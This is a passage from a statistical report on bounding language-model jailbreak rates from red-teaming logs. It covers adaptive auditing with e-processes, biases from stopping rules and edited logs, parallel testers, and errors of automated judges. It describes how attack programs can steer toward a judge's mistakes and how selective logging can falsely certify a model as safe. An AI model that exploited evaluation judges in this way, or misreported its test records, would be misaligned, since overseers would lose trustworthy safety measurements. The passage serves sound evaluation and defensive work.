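Angell and colleagues go further and forecast the most dangerous request in a large set of unseen ones. They estimated the risk of 30% of their rewritten requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately. But they split the requests at random, so both parts came from the same distribution. An attacker who finds Tom's prompt will send it every time, however rarely it occurs in $D$. A developer who fears that attacker needs to know whether such a prompt exists, and $R_D$ can be close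 to zero whether or not it does.

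## The view that adaptive red teaming can test for failure modes but not estimate a rate

A red-teamer who breaks a model has shown that it can be broken, however she chose the attack. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, by Siyu Zhou, Patrick Vossler and colleagues, turns this observation into a statistical test. The test is meant for audits of perhaps 10 to 50 cases, in which the auditor decides what to try next, and when to stop, as the results come in. Zhou and colleagues use it to test whether the model has a failure mode (a sizeable group of inputs on which it performs badly), not to estimate a rate.

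They give up on estimating the average because the auditor seeks out hard cases and follows no stated sampling rule. A cleverer analysis wouldn't help. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request, while another refuses only the handful of prompts that Ruth likes to send and complies with everything else. Ruth's record would look the same for both, so no test could use it to tell a rate of zero under $D$ from a rate near 100%.

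### The model's null and the auditor's null

In what follows, an attempt is a pass if the model behaves acceptably and a failure if it doesn't. A jailbreak is therefore a failure, even though the attacker succeeded.

The test needs a distribution $D$ over inputs, a minimum group size $\varepsilon$ and a required pass rate $q$. A group $S$ is any set of inputs that makes up at least $\varepsilon$ of $D$, and $V(S)$ is the average pass rate for inputs drawn from $D$ within that set. The model's null hypothesis is that every such group meets the requirement:

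$$V(S)\ge q\quad\text{for every } S \text{ with } D(S)\ge\varepsilon .$$

Nobody has to list the groups in advance, whereas *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) requires the auditor to do so. That paper tests whether a model treats people in different groups alike, and its auditor may also stop at any time.

Before each attempt, the auditor in Zhou and colleagues' method picks a group $S_t$ in the light of the history and draws one input at random from $D$ within it. The auditor's null hypothesis is that her strategy will have found a failure mode by attempt $m$ and will stay with failure modes from then on:

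$$V(S_t)<q\quad\text{for every } t\ge m .$$

The number $m$ is the audit budget. Rejecting the model's null means the model has a failure mode, and rejecting the auditor's null means the model has passed this particular audit. Both hypotheses are false if the model has a failure mode that the auditor never finds, so they are not opposites.

### Betting against the model

*Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) applies the gambler's argument to a weather forecaster who chooses each day's forecast on a whim. A sceptic who bets at the forecaster's announced odds and turns $1 into $1,000 without borrowing has convincing evidence against the forecaster, even though nobody planned the sequence of bets. A red-teamer who changes her attack after every reply is in the same position as the sceptic.

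Statisticians call such a running measure of evidence an e-process. It is never negative. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the auditor stops, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that one divided by the evidence is a valid p-value, so evidence of 20 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. E-processes can also bound averages, as in *CELEUS*, where the program knows the probability of each draw.

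Zhou and colleagues' simplest e-process is a likelihood ratio. After each attempt, it multiplies the evidence by the result's probability at a lower pass rate divided by its probability at the required rate $q$. If the required rate is 95% and the lower rate is 80%, a failure multiplies the evidence by $0.20/0.05=4$ and a pass by $0.80/0.95\approx0.84$. For a group that passes exactly 95% of the time, the expected multiplier is $0.05\times4+0.95\times0.842=1$. For a group that passes more often, it is below 1, so an auditor can't expect to increase the evidence by switching between groups that meet the requirement.

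Two failures raise the evidence to at most 16. Three failures and six passes bring it to $64\times0.357=22.8$, so three failures within the first nine attempts are enough to reject the model's null. A seventh pass before the third failure would leave the evidence at 19.2, just short of the level needed to reject.

If the auditor has found a group that really passes 80% of the time, the evidence typically reaches 20 after about 21 attempts. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the likelihood ratio is the natural bet here because, when the alternative is correct, no other bet makes wealth grow faster in the long run. If the alternative is wrong, the evidence may never build up. A group that passes 90% of the time fails at twice the permitted rate, but the bet assumes a 20% failure rate, so the evidence shrinks by about 1.6% per attempt. Zhou and colleagues therefore also offer a version that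 replaces the 80% with an estimate from the earlier scores.

The auditor may also need time to learn where the model is weak. After 40 straight passes, the evidence in the example has fallen to 0.001, and it would take eight failures in a row to bring it to 20. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by dividing the initial stake among gamblers who start at different attempts. If the auditor gives a hundredth of the stake to each of the first 100 starting points, five failures in a row after the 40 passes are enough to reach 20.

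Splitting the stake also shows how searching weakens the evidence from a single success. Shafer describes a scientist who tries 20 chemicals and finds one effect that is significant at the 5% level. In betting terms, she put $1 on each chemical and got $20 back from one, so she has only broken even. But if she bets more cautiously and carries her winnings forward, 20 mildly promising results can multiply into strong evidence. Red-teamers who try 20 families of attack can do the same, as long as they keep the losing bets in the record.

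This test uses much the same mathematics as the martingale bounds on the average rate of the attempts made. Tom's record gave a lower limit of 73.6% on his average success rate. If each of his attempts had been a random draw from a group that makes up at least 5% of $D$, we could conclude that at least one of those groups fails at least 73.6% of the time. So the method can only give a lower limit on the failure rate of the worst group.

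### What it takes to pass

Weak evidence against a model is not evidence in its favour. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, give the extreme case of a gambler who never stakes anything, so her wealth stays at 1 however false the hypothesis is. Zhou and colleagues need a second bet, against the auditor, to pass a model.

This bet starts once the auditor has spent the budget. Suppose we test a pass rate of 99% against the required 95%. Each pass multiplies the evidence by $0.99/0.95\approx1.042$, so it takes about 73 straight passes to reach 20. A failure multiplies the evidence by $0.01/0.05=0.2$, which takes another 39 passes to make up. With a budget of 40, the model can't pass before about the 112th attempt.

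Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do much better than one that ignores the earlier passes. Before attempt $m$, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode may have the same record as one who never will. A test that often passed the model early in the second case would also do so in the first, where passing it is an error. Any test with a 5% error rate therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing the model early, even when passing it would be correct.

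A second theorem allows the auditor to run both tests together. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, because an auditor can't settle on a failure mode in a model that has none. At most one of the two verdicts can therefore be an error, so a threshold of 20 for each test keeps the joint error rate at 5%, instead of the threshold of 40 that two tests would ordinarily require.

The theorem that links the two nulls requires the auditor's strategy to be asymptotically consistent. This means that, whenever a failure mode exists, the pass rates of the groups the strategy selects converge to a value below $q$. As the budget grows without limit, the two nulls become complements, and the auditor's null is true exactly when the model has a failure mode. Passing the audit would then certify the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest several ways to achieve consistency, including random sampling combined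 with a regression of the scores on the inputs, and bandit algorithms that search for the worst group.

But the theorem describes a limit, so we can't use it to tell whether 40 attempts, or 40,000, are enough for a given auditor. With a finite budget, rejecting the auditor's null shows only that at least one group she chose from attempt $m$ onwards had a pass rate of at least $q$. Ruth could pass the model with her usual prompts while Tom was jailbreaking it with his.

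Zhou and colleagues suggest matching the budget to the number of cases a typical user might try, but determined attackers try far more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters designed to block jailbreaks. Red-teamers attacked them about 198,000 times over 1,736 hours and took 30 hours to discover the attack that the paper reports. At the campaign's average of 114 attempts an hour, an audit with a budget of 40 could have passed the system after about an hour without a failure.

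### Planted weaknesses and clinical notes

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues planted weaknesses of known size. They used the 448 graduate-level science questions in GPQA but simulated the answers instead of asking a model. In every version, biology and physics questions had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer, the required rate. For the 187 chemistry questions, the chance was 25% to 40% in the most degraded version, 60% to 77% in the mildest, and 92% to 96% in a version with no failure mode. The minimum group size was 5%, the budget was 40, and the audit ended after at most 250 questions. They repeated each setting 100 times.

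Some auditors followed a plan fixed in advance. One sampled evenly across the known subjects and levels, and another used a model of accuracy fitted to 30 extra questions. The adaptive auditor retrained a small group of neural networks after every answer and concentrated on the questions they predicted would go worst. It found the weakness far more often than the auditors with fixed plans, and it did best with the test that both estimates the failure rate and splits the stake among starting points. An auditor given the weak group from the start needed only 15 to 25 questions.

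The planned auditors often passed the flawed systems. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, since the systems had passed those specific audits, but warn that readers may take them as a sign of robustness. When there was no failure mode, every method usually passed the system and none falsely reported a weakness. The adaptive auditors took longer to pass these systems because they kept returning to the lowest-scoring groups. The results were similar with budgets of 10 and 70.

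The second experiment used a real system, a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems or substance use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Zhou and colleagues required 83% agreement, and 11 categories fell short. They ran 40 audits of up to 400 comparisons each, again with a budget of 40.

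The adaptive auditor had only embeddings of the notes and the category definitions, with no information about which categories were weak. It still learned to sample the less accurate categories more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). The same test as before detected failure most often and with the fewest comparisons, except when the auditor was given the poorly performing categories in advance.

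These results are encouraging for finding large weaknesses. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, and the 11 weak categories made up 39% of the comparisons. Even in a further experiment on bird photographs, the group with the lowest accuracy covered 18 of 200 species, or 9%. An auditor who draws at random will find groups this large within a few attempts, and the main difficulty is recognising them.

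### Weaknesses smaller than a group

A jailbreak may make up almost none of the input distribution. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the result that the worst group of a given size consists of the worst inputs, taken from worst to best until the group is large enough. We can use this to see when a jailbreak would count as a failure mode. Suppose a set of prompts always produces jailbreaks and all other prompts are safe. If the minimum group size is 5% of $D$ and the jailbreaks make up 0.25% of $D$, then one twentieth of the worst group is jailbreaks and the rest is safe prompts, so the model passes on exactly 95% of the group. Any smaller set of jailbreaks is consistent with the model's null hypothesis, even though every prompt in it produces a jailbreak.

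If Tom's prompt occurs once in a million draws from $D$, the worst group of 5% fails only 0.0016% of the time. For comparison, the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of production queries. Some of those queries were presumably harmless, and that figure excludes attacks that got past the filters. But even if every refused query would have produced a jailbreak without the filters, the worst group of 5% would have passed 99% of the time, so a model with no filters could meet a 95% requirement.

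The obvious remedy is a smaller $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues suggest setting it to the size of a real group that needs protection. In their example of predicting doses of a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data. Jailbreaks have no such natural minimum. But $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in the likelihood ratio, so three failures in nine attempts would reject the model's null just as strongly with groups of one input in 100,000. The auditor would only have to find such a group and draw from it at random.

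For a model that rarely fails, a plain random sample can also certify that no failure mode exists, which an adaptive audit can't do without a strong auditor. A group that makes up at least $\varepsilon$ of $D$ and has a jailbreak rate $r$ contributes at least $\varepsilon r$ to $R_D$, so

$$r\le\frac{R_D}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $R_D$ is at most 0.25%, no group that makes up 5% or more of $D$ can have a jailbreak rate above 5%. About 1,200 random draws from $D$ without a jailbreak establish that bound on $R_D$ with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing the same 5% limit for groups as small as one in 100,000 inputs would take about 6 million such draws. This method wouldn't have worked for the clinical system, which disagreed with the experts 12% of the time overall. The adaptive audit is most useful for systems like that, where errors are common and the question is whether they cluster.

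*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to reach smaller groups by extrapolation. It estimates each query's chance of eliciting the unwanted behaviour, then measures how that chance grows from the worst 1% of 1,000 queries to the worst 0.1%. It extends this trend to predict the chance for the worst 0.001%, which would matter if the model received 100,000 queries. The forecast could warn a developer about jailbreaks that the audit would miss. But it can be sensitive to which queries are used for the evaluation, and it assumes that later queries come from the same distribution. It also lacks the fixed error rate that makes the e-process attractive.

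### Prompts that people write

The test requires prompts to be drawn at random within each group, but red-teamers write their own. Suppose one prompt in 100 in a group always produces a jailbreak and the rest never do. The model passes 99% of the time on random draws, so it meets the requirement. A red-teamer who can tell which prompts work may send three of them in a row and raise the evidence to 64. The jailbreaks she found are real, but the test has wrongly rejected the hypothesis that the model meets the requirement. The 5% error rate doesn't apply here because she didn't draw her prompts at random.

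The experiments with GPQA don't show how serious this problem is. In the version with no failure mode, every question had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer, so an auditor who picked the worst questions would have found none below the required rate and would have raised no more false alarms than one who picked questions at random.

In an appendix on generated test cases, Zhou and colleagues say that an auditor would ideally know that her group is large enough and generate inputs as if drawn from $D$ within it. They think she could plausibly know the group's size if she knows the application well, but say that matching $D$ depends heavily on how well she can generate inputs. If she can't reproduce $D$, they recommend describing the audit in terms of the process that generated the inputs. A detected failure then means that the model does badly on some group, which may be smaller than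 $\varepsilon$. An audit that finds nothing applies only to the distribution of inputs that the process produces, which may be biased.

This reply is fair when a program generates prompts by a fixed random rule. A red-teamer could define a family of attacks, such as requests for phishing e-mails presented as staff training, and let a program vary the company, job title and wording. Three failures in nine random draws would show that the family as a whole works more than 5% of the time. If she defines $D$ over known attacks instead of ordinary traffic, the family could easily exceed the minimum size. She would have to state that the result describes her program's version of the family.

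The reply helps less when a person writes each prompt after reading the last answer. The way she generates prompts changes between attempts, so there is no fixed distribution to define a group's size. She can still use fresh conversations to test the hypothesis that the worst-case rate is at most 5%. This is the model's null hypothesis without the minimum group size, and it needs no random draws within groups because it covers every prompt she could write. Three jailbreaks within nine attempts reject it, however she chose the prompts.

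A developer may well want a stricter limit than 5%. If the requirement is that every prompt passes at least 99.9% of the time, and the bet is on a pass rate of 95%, each jailbreak multiplies the evidence against the model by 50. One jailbreak in the first 19 attempts is enough to reject the claim that the model meets the requirement. To pass the audit, the model would need at least 2,995 straight passes after the budget ran out, and the result would still apply only to the strategy that chose the prompts.

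## What dependence between attempts breaks, and what it leaves intact

The martingale limits on the average rate, on $R_D$ and on the failure rate of a group all require that, given the history, the next score has the expected value that the analysis assigns to it. For a plain log of attempts, that value is $p_t$. When this condition fails, it is usually because someone decided whether to record a reply, or how to count it, after reading it.

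### Choosing prompts and stopping early

Ordinary estimates can mislead even when the log is complete. Suppose every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and a red-teamer stops at her first success, on attempt $N$, and reports a rate of $1/N$. Her report averages

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\right]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac1n\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

For $p=1\%$ this is 4.65%, which follows from an example in Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* Half of these campaigns last at most 69 attempts, so half of the reports are 1.45% or higher, and the few campaigns that succeed on the first or second attempt produce reports of 100% or 50%. The half-stake limit is 10.4% after one success in 69 attempts. After a success on the first attempt, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it correctly excludes no rate.

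The Clopper–Pearson interval happens to work under this stopping rule, excluding the true rate of 1% in only about 2% of campaigns. It fails when the red-teamer uses the interval itself to decide when to stop. Suppose she wants to certify a rate below 1% and stops as soon as the one-sided 95% limit falls below 1%. That takes 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. If the true rate is exactly 1%, she has about a 12% chance of falsely certifying it as lower within 1,000 attempts, and without a deadline she is sure to do so eventually. With the half-stake limit, her chance never exceeds 5%.

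She can cause the same failure with a fixed quota of 1,000 attempts, purely through her choice of prompts. She sends prompts that work 1% of the time until she has seen unusually few successes for the number of attempts, then fills the quota with prompts that never work. The number of successes and the sum of the $p_t$ both stop growing, and the Clopper–Pearson limit on the average rate is again too low about 12% of the time.

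Red-teamers who favour whatever has worked also distort the observed success rates of individual prompts. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three attempts. Two prompts each work half the time. The red-teamer sends each once, then repeats the one that did better, or the first if they tie. On average, each prompt's observed rate is 43.75%. A prompt that fails by bad luck may not be tried again, while one that succeeds by good luck gets more attempts, which pull its average back towards 50%.

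Shin and colleagues show that this downward bias is only part of the story. If $\hat\mu$ is a prompt's observed rate, $\mu$ its true rate and $N$ the number of attempts with it, then at any stopping time

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]-\mu=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

Favouring successful prompts makes the covariance positive and the bias negative. Stopping at a success reverses both signs. Picking the best prompt afterwards also biases its observed success rate upwards. If 20 prompts each work 10% of the time and a red-teamer sends each one ten times, the highest observed success rate averages about 30%.

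None of this affects a martingale limit on the whole log. An analyst can also compute a separate limit for each prompt, because the gambler knows which prompt is coming before she bets. An analyst who reports only the most striking of 20 such limits has to divide the error allowance by 20, which replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln 400$.

### The Bayesian view of stopping

Many Bayesians would say the stopping rule doesn't matter. If all attempts share one success probability $p$, the likelihood of a record with $S$ successes in $n$ attempts is proportional to $p^S(1-p)^{n-S}$, whether the red-teamer planned $n$ attempts or decided when to stop along the way. The conclusion then depends only on the record and the prior, which is the analyst's initial distribution over possible rates. With a uniform prior, one success in 69 attempts gives an updated distribution with a mean of 2.8% in both cases.

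*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies this approach to model evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute. The program stops testing once a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the rate with 97% probability given the prior and the data, is narrow enough. In nine experiments of about 2,000 planned trials each, stopping at a width of five percentage points would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and moved the score by at most 2.2 points. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the width by five before deciding whether to stop, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success can appear. The nine experiments never triggered this safeguard, which Pilditch tests separately.

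If the jailbreak rates of the models tested follow the prior, 95% of the 95% credible intervals contain the true rate under any stopping rule. This Bayesian guarantee is an average over the prior and doesn't ensure 95% coverage for any single model. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit equals the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for a record with one more failed jailbreak attempt, so the red-teamer who stops when the limit falls below 1% still has about a 12% chance of a false certificate.

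Adaptive attacks raise a more serious problem. Pilditch requires exchangeable observations, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same in any order, and recommends presenting the test items in random order. A red-teamer who learns from replies produces neither exchangeable observations nor a random order. In the ten-attempt campaign, all four successes came in the second half because the red-teamer had found a better framing. A Bayesian can model that learning, but must then specify how one prompt's chance of success relates to another's, which was the weak point of the regression approach.

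### Records that someone edits after the reply

Discarding attempts according to their outcome invalidates every method discussed so far. Suppose each of 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of success and ten succeed, but the tester then deletes some of the successes as flukes or formatting errors. The table gives the half-stake limit calculated from the remaining attempts.

| What the tester keeps | Record | Upper limit |
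|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 of 1,000 | 1.98% |
| All failures and half the successes | 5 of 995 | 1.29% |
| All failures and one success | 1 of 991 | 0.74% |
| Failures only | 0 of 990 | 0.60% |

The last two limits are false. Relabelling nine of the successes as failures instead of deleting them also gives 0.74%. More attempts would make the error worse, because the limit would approach the rate in the edited log.

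An analyst who knows how many attempts are missing can correct an upper limit by counting each of them as a success, or a lower limit by counting each as a failure. In the last row, this brings the upper limit back to 1.98%. She may also restrict the log by any criterion fixed before the reply, such as the topic of the prompt, if she names the restriction in advance.

Retrying a prompt and logging only one reply is a less obvious way to edit the log. Suppose a testing program repeats every prompt that produces a jailbreak, to confirm the result, and logs only the last reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time is then logged as a success with probability $0.01^2$, or 0.01%. With such prompts, about nine in ten campaigns of 1,000 attempts would have no logged jailbreaks and a limit of 0.30%. Attackers are tempted to inflate the rate instead. If they log only the most harmful of ten replies,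 the same prompt appears to work 9.6% of the time. That figure is legitimate if they define an attempt as a batch of ten replies before they begin, but it is then a rate per batch.

A tester can also mislead by choosing where the record starts. In 10,000 attempts with a 1% chance of success each, the longest run without a success averages about 515 attempts. Taken by itself, a run of that length gives a clean-record limit of 0.58%, which is below the true rate of 1%.

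Settings chosen in hindsight cause the same kind of error, though sometimes a small one. If an analyst picks the stake $\lambda$ that gives the lowest limit after seeing the scores, and every $p_t$ is 1%, the chance that the limit falls below 1% at some point in 1,000 attempts is about 7% instead of at most 5%. With sampling weights the error can be much larger. Take the earlier example of an outright request and a role play, with $R_D=5.9\%$ and equal chances of drawing either. When the role play succeeds, the program raises its probability to 0.9. If the program makes this update before it writes the log, it gives the success a weight of $0.1/0.9$ instead of $0.1/0.5$. The expected reweighted score drops to

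$$0.5\times1.8\times0.01+0.5\times\tfrac19\times0.5=0.037,$$

and no number of attempts will correct it.

### Patches, memory and repeated replies

Some kinds of dependence leave a limit valid but make it easy to misread. Suppose 50 of 500 attempts jailbreak a model, the developer patches it, and the next 500 attempts all fail. The half-stake limit for the whole log is 7.4%, but this limits the average rate across both versions. The developer should start a new record at the patch, which gives the new version a clean-record limit of 0.60%. The new limit is valid because the developer chooses the starting point before seeing any of the new replies. If the developer tests ten patches this way and publishes only the best result, the error allowance has to cover all ten, and the limit rises to 1.1%. If a provider changes a model without notice, the limit still applies to the average rate across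 all versions that answered, but the testers don't know where to start a new record.

Memory can make a model look safer than it is for a newcomer. Suppose each prompt has a 5% chance of jailbreaking the model on a fresh account, but after ten attempts the provider flags the account and refuses everything. A red-teamer who makes 1,000 attempts from one account has a 60% chance of recording no jailbreaks. If she records none, her upper limit of 0.30% is correct, since the average rate over those attempts is 0.05%, but an attacker with a new account still has a 5% chance on the first try. Memory can also make the model look less safe, if earlier conversations have made it more compliant. To measure what a newcomer can do, the tester needs to clear the memory and open a new account before each attempt, or treat everything done on one account as a single campaign.

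If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, each $p_t$ is 0 or 1. The score equals $p_t$, so the observed share is exactly the average rate of the attempts made. Sending a refused prompt 1,000 times gives a formal limit of 0.30%, but the 999 repeats add no information. A cache that returns stored replies has the same effect. Chance can still enter through the choice of prompts. If a computer draws 1,000 prompts from $D$ and ten succeed, the average rate of those attempts is exactly 1%, while the half-stake limit on $R_D$ is 1.98%. Both figures use the same scores, but for the second, the history ends before the computer draws each prompt.

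### Red-teamers who work in parallel

When several people test a model at once, someone has to put their attempts in order. Ordering them by when the replies arrive can make the limit too low, because refusals are often shorter than jailbreaks and so arrive sooner. Suppose a team launches 100 attempts together, each with a 10% chance of success, and the refusals return first. If the team computes the clean-record limit before the remaining replies arrive, when the log holds about 90 failures and no successes, it gets 3.3%.

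Numbering the attempts at launch solves this, as long as the analyst waits for every reply or counts the outstanding ones as successes. With ten replies outstanding and counted as successes, the half-stake limit is 18.9%. Team members can share whatever they find between attempts.

Sharing discoveries in the middle of a conversation is harder to handle. Suppose Tom starts a long conversation, Ruth finds a jailbreak a minute later, and Tom uses her discovery in his remaining turns. His conversation comes first in launch order, but its outcome now depends on hers, so her score no longer has the expected value $p_t$ given the earlier log entries. The team can avoid this by working in rounds and exchanging notes only after every conversation in the round has finished. Alternatively, it can log each turn as a separate attempt, but the limit then applies to turns instead of conversations.

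### What the judge counts

Even a perfect log yields a limit only on the judge's verdicts. Suppose a share $a$ of the replies are real jailbreaks. The judge flags a share $s$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other replies. The share of replies that it flags is then, on average,

$$v=s\,a+f\,(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{v-f}{s-f}.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use the first equation to show that a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to interpret the jailbreak rates it measures. In their example, two models are each jailbroken half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, but it measures rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model.

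Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models grade the same 900 replies by the same written rules. The share labelled as compliance with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 24.8% for gpt-oss-20b. Treated as campaign records, these verdicts would give half-stake limits of 2.0% and 32%, each valid for its own judge. Llama found compliance in only 8 of the 152 replies that the study's reference judge counted as compliant. If the reference judge is right and Llama catches only about 5% of jailbreaks, a limit of 0.30% on Llama's verdicts allows a real rate of up to 5.7%. On a second set of replies, Llama labelled none as compliant but still agreed with the reference judge on 78%, because most were clear refusals.

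Most of the missed replies were classed as evasive. The grading rules described evasion partly by its style, such as fiction or an educational overview, and several attacks present harmful content in those styles. In the first set, fictional framing produced 26 replies that the reference judge labelled compliant, but Llama and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of them compliant. A red-teamer who relied on either judge for feedback would have given up on fiction while it was working. The reference judge may also be too lenient, since it put the compliance rate at 17% on a sample where human annotators put it at 27%.

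Judges also flag harmless replies by mistake, and attackers can find these errors. *MT-JailBench*, a test suite for attacks over several turns by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), treats the judge as part of the attack because many attacks use its verdicts to decide whether to continue, retry or start again. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless replies but 60% of harmless replies in some odd style. An attack program that follows the verdicts will drift towards that style. If it then gets 1,000 replies in that style, all harmless, the judge will flag about 600. Correcting for the known 1% error, and assuming that the judge catches 90% of real jailbreaks, gives an estimated jailbreak rate of $(0.60-0.01)/(0.90-0.01)$, or 66%, when the true rate is zero.

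An attacker can exploit a judge's errors through repetition alone, without any feedback. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 as a jailbreak, an attacker who samples 10,000 independent harmless replies is almost certain to get at least one false success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that this happens. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges often did little better than chance. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one of them, JailJudge, had a ranking score between 0.48 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human ratings of harm didn't rise consistently as the attacks optimised their prompts. On Gemma 3 1B, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which samples many slightly altered versions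 of a prompt, had the lowest rate after correction for false flags.

The "coin flip" in the title was measured only on replies that another automated judge had already flagged. The sample therefore leaves out the easy refusals, on which judges do much better, and it can't be used to estimate how many jailbreaks the first judge missed. But flagged replies are the ones that produce a reported success rate. Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges sometimes all agreed on a wrong verdict.

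### Correcting the verdicts

The usual correction estimates $s$ and $f$ from a set of replies that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts these estimates into the equation for $a$ and widens the confidence interval to account for their uncertainty. The method allows the true rate to differ between the labelled set and the test, but it assumes that $s$ and $f$ stay the same. An attacker who steers towards the judge's mistakes changes $f$.

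These error rates can differ between models even when nobody is attacking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions and measured the judge's quality by $s-f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. With Mistral Large as the judge, $s-f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one model's error rates for the other can make the worse model appear better with high confidence.

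Low jailbreak rates are especially hard to correct for the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold by converting that threshold into one for the judge's verdicts. If the judge flags 90% of real jailbreaks ($s=0.90$) and 2% of harmless replies ($f=0.02$), then at a real jailbreak rate of 1% it flags 2.88% of replies, and more than two thirds of those flags are false. An estimate of $f$ from 200 harmless replies has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the real jailbreak rate. The test also requires independent samples from one distribution, so it doesn't apply to an adaptive campaign as it stands.

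Random human checks avoid these assumptions. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a person check each item with a known probability $\pi_t$. This probability may depend on the judge's verdict and on everything seen so far, but it never falls below a fixed minimum. Weighting each checked item by $1/\pi_t$ and counting unchecked items as zero gives the right expected value, however bad the judge is. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) had already used known labelling probabilities in a similar way to keep an e-process valid.

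Gao and colleagues assume that the items are independent draws from one population because they want to estimate a fixed average. The weighting doesn't require this assumption. In an adaptive campaign, it bounds the average chance, over the attempts made, that a human would call the reply harmful.

Suppose an attack program makes 10,000 attempts and the judge flags 300. People read all 300 and a random tenth of the other 9,700, about 1,270 replies in all. Since no weight exceeds 10, we can reuse the bet for prompts drawn partly from $D$, with half the stake. If people find 100 harmful replies among the flagged ones and none in the random tenth, the average rate of harmful replies is below 1.6% with 95% confidence. If they also find one in the random tenth, the limit rises to 1.8%. Both limits hold even if the attack program has spent the whole campaign exploiting the judge.

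Human labels also contain errors. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of replies in one set and 79% in the other. With human checking, the limit therefore applies to the annotators' verdicts instead of the judge's. The annotators' verdicts are closer to what most people mean by harm, but they depend on clear instructions.

### A checklist for the log

Bin Safi recommends that anyone who publishes a jailbreak rate name the exact judge, print its grading rules and give the number of replies in every category. A column with no compliant replies beside hundreds of evasive ones is a warning that costs nothing to print. A martingale limit also depends on how the team keeps the log:

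1. Before the campaign, define an attempt: one reply, a batch of a stated size, or a whole conversation. Fix the judge, the grading rules, the confidence level and the stake.
2. Number each attempt when the prompt goes out. Record the prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, the account and anything the model may remember.
3. If a program draws prompts at random, save the probabilities in force before the draw.
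4. Keep every attempt, including errors, timeouts and retries. For an upper limit, count a missing or outstanding score as a success.
5. Keep the judge's original verdicts. If people review only the flagged replies, set that rule in advance and describe the result as a limit on verdicts after review.
6. Start a new record when the model, its filters or the judge changes, and divide the error allowance among all the records from which the published result could come.
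7. Clear the memory between attempts, or state that the limit covers one continuing account.
8. Let parallel red-teamers share their finds between rounds, not in the middle of a conversation.
9. Send a random sample of the unflagged replies to human reviewers, and record each reply's chance of selection.
10. Publish the number of attempts and successes with the limit, and say whether it bounds the average rate of the attempts made or a rate under a stated distribution.

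## Whether one attacker's record limits what other attackers can do

We can use a well-kept log to bound the jailbreak rate for the red-teamer, team or attack program that produced it. Developers also worry about people who haven't attacked yet, who may have other prompts, more patience or better tools. We can learn a good deal about what they could do from one attacker's successes, but much less from that attacker's failures.

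### Why lower limits carry over and upper limits do not

As Tom's record illustrated, a lower limit on the average rate is also a lower limit on the worst-case rate. In fresh conversations, $p_t$ is simply $p(x_t)$, the success probability of the prompt sent, and an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it:

$$\bar p_n\le\max_{t\le n}p(x_t)\le p_{\max}.$$

The middle term matters in practice because at least one prompt in the log works at least as often as the lower limit. Another attacker who learns which prompt it is can match that rate without any skill. Tom's lower limit of 73.6% applies to anyone who copies his prompt.

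An upper limit $u$ on $\bar p_n$ puts no ceiling on $p_{\max}$. For the rate under a stated distribution we can write

$$R_D=\bar p_n+(R_D-\bar p_n)\le u+(R_D-\bar p_n),$$

so $u$ is sure to cover $R_D$ only if the bracket is zero or negative. In other words, the attacker must have done at least as well on average as random draws from $D$. Ruth did not. If $D$ produces Tom's prompt 1% of the time, $R_D$ is at least 0.8%, well above her limit of 0.30%.

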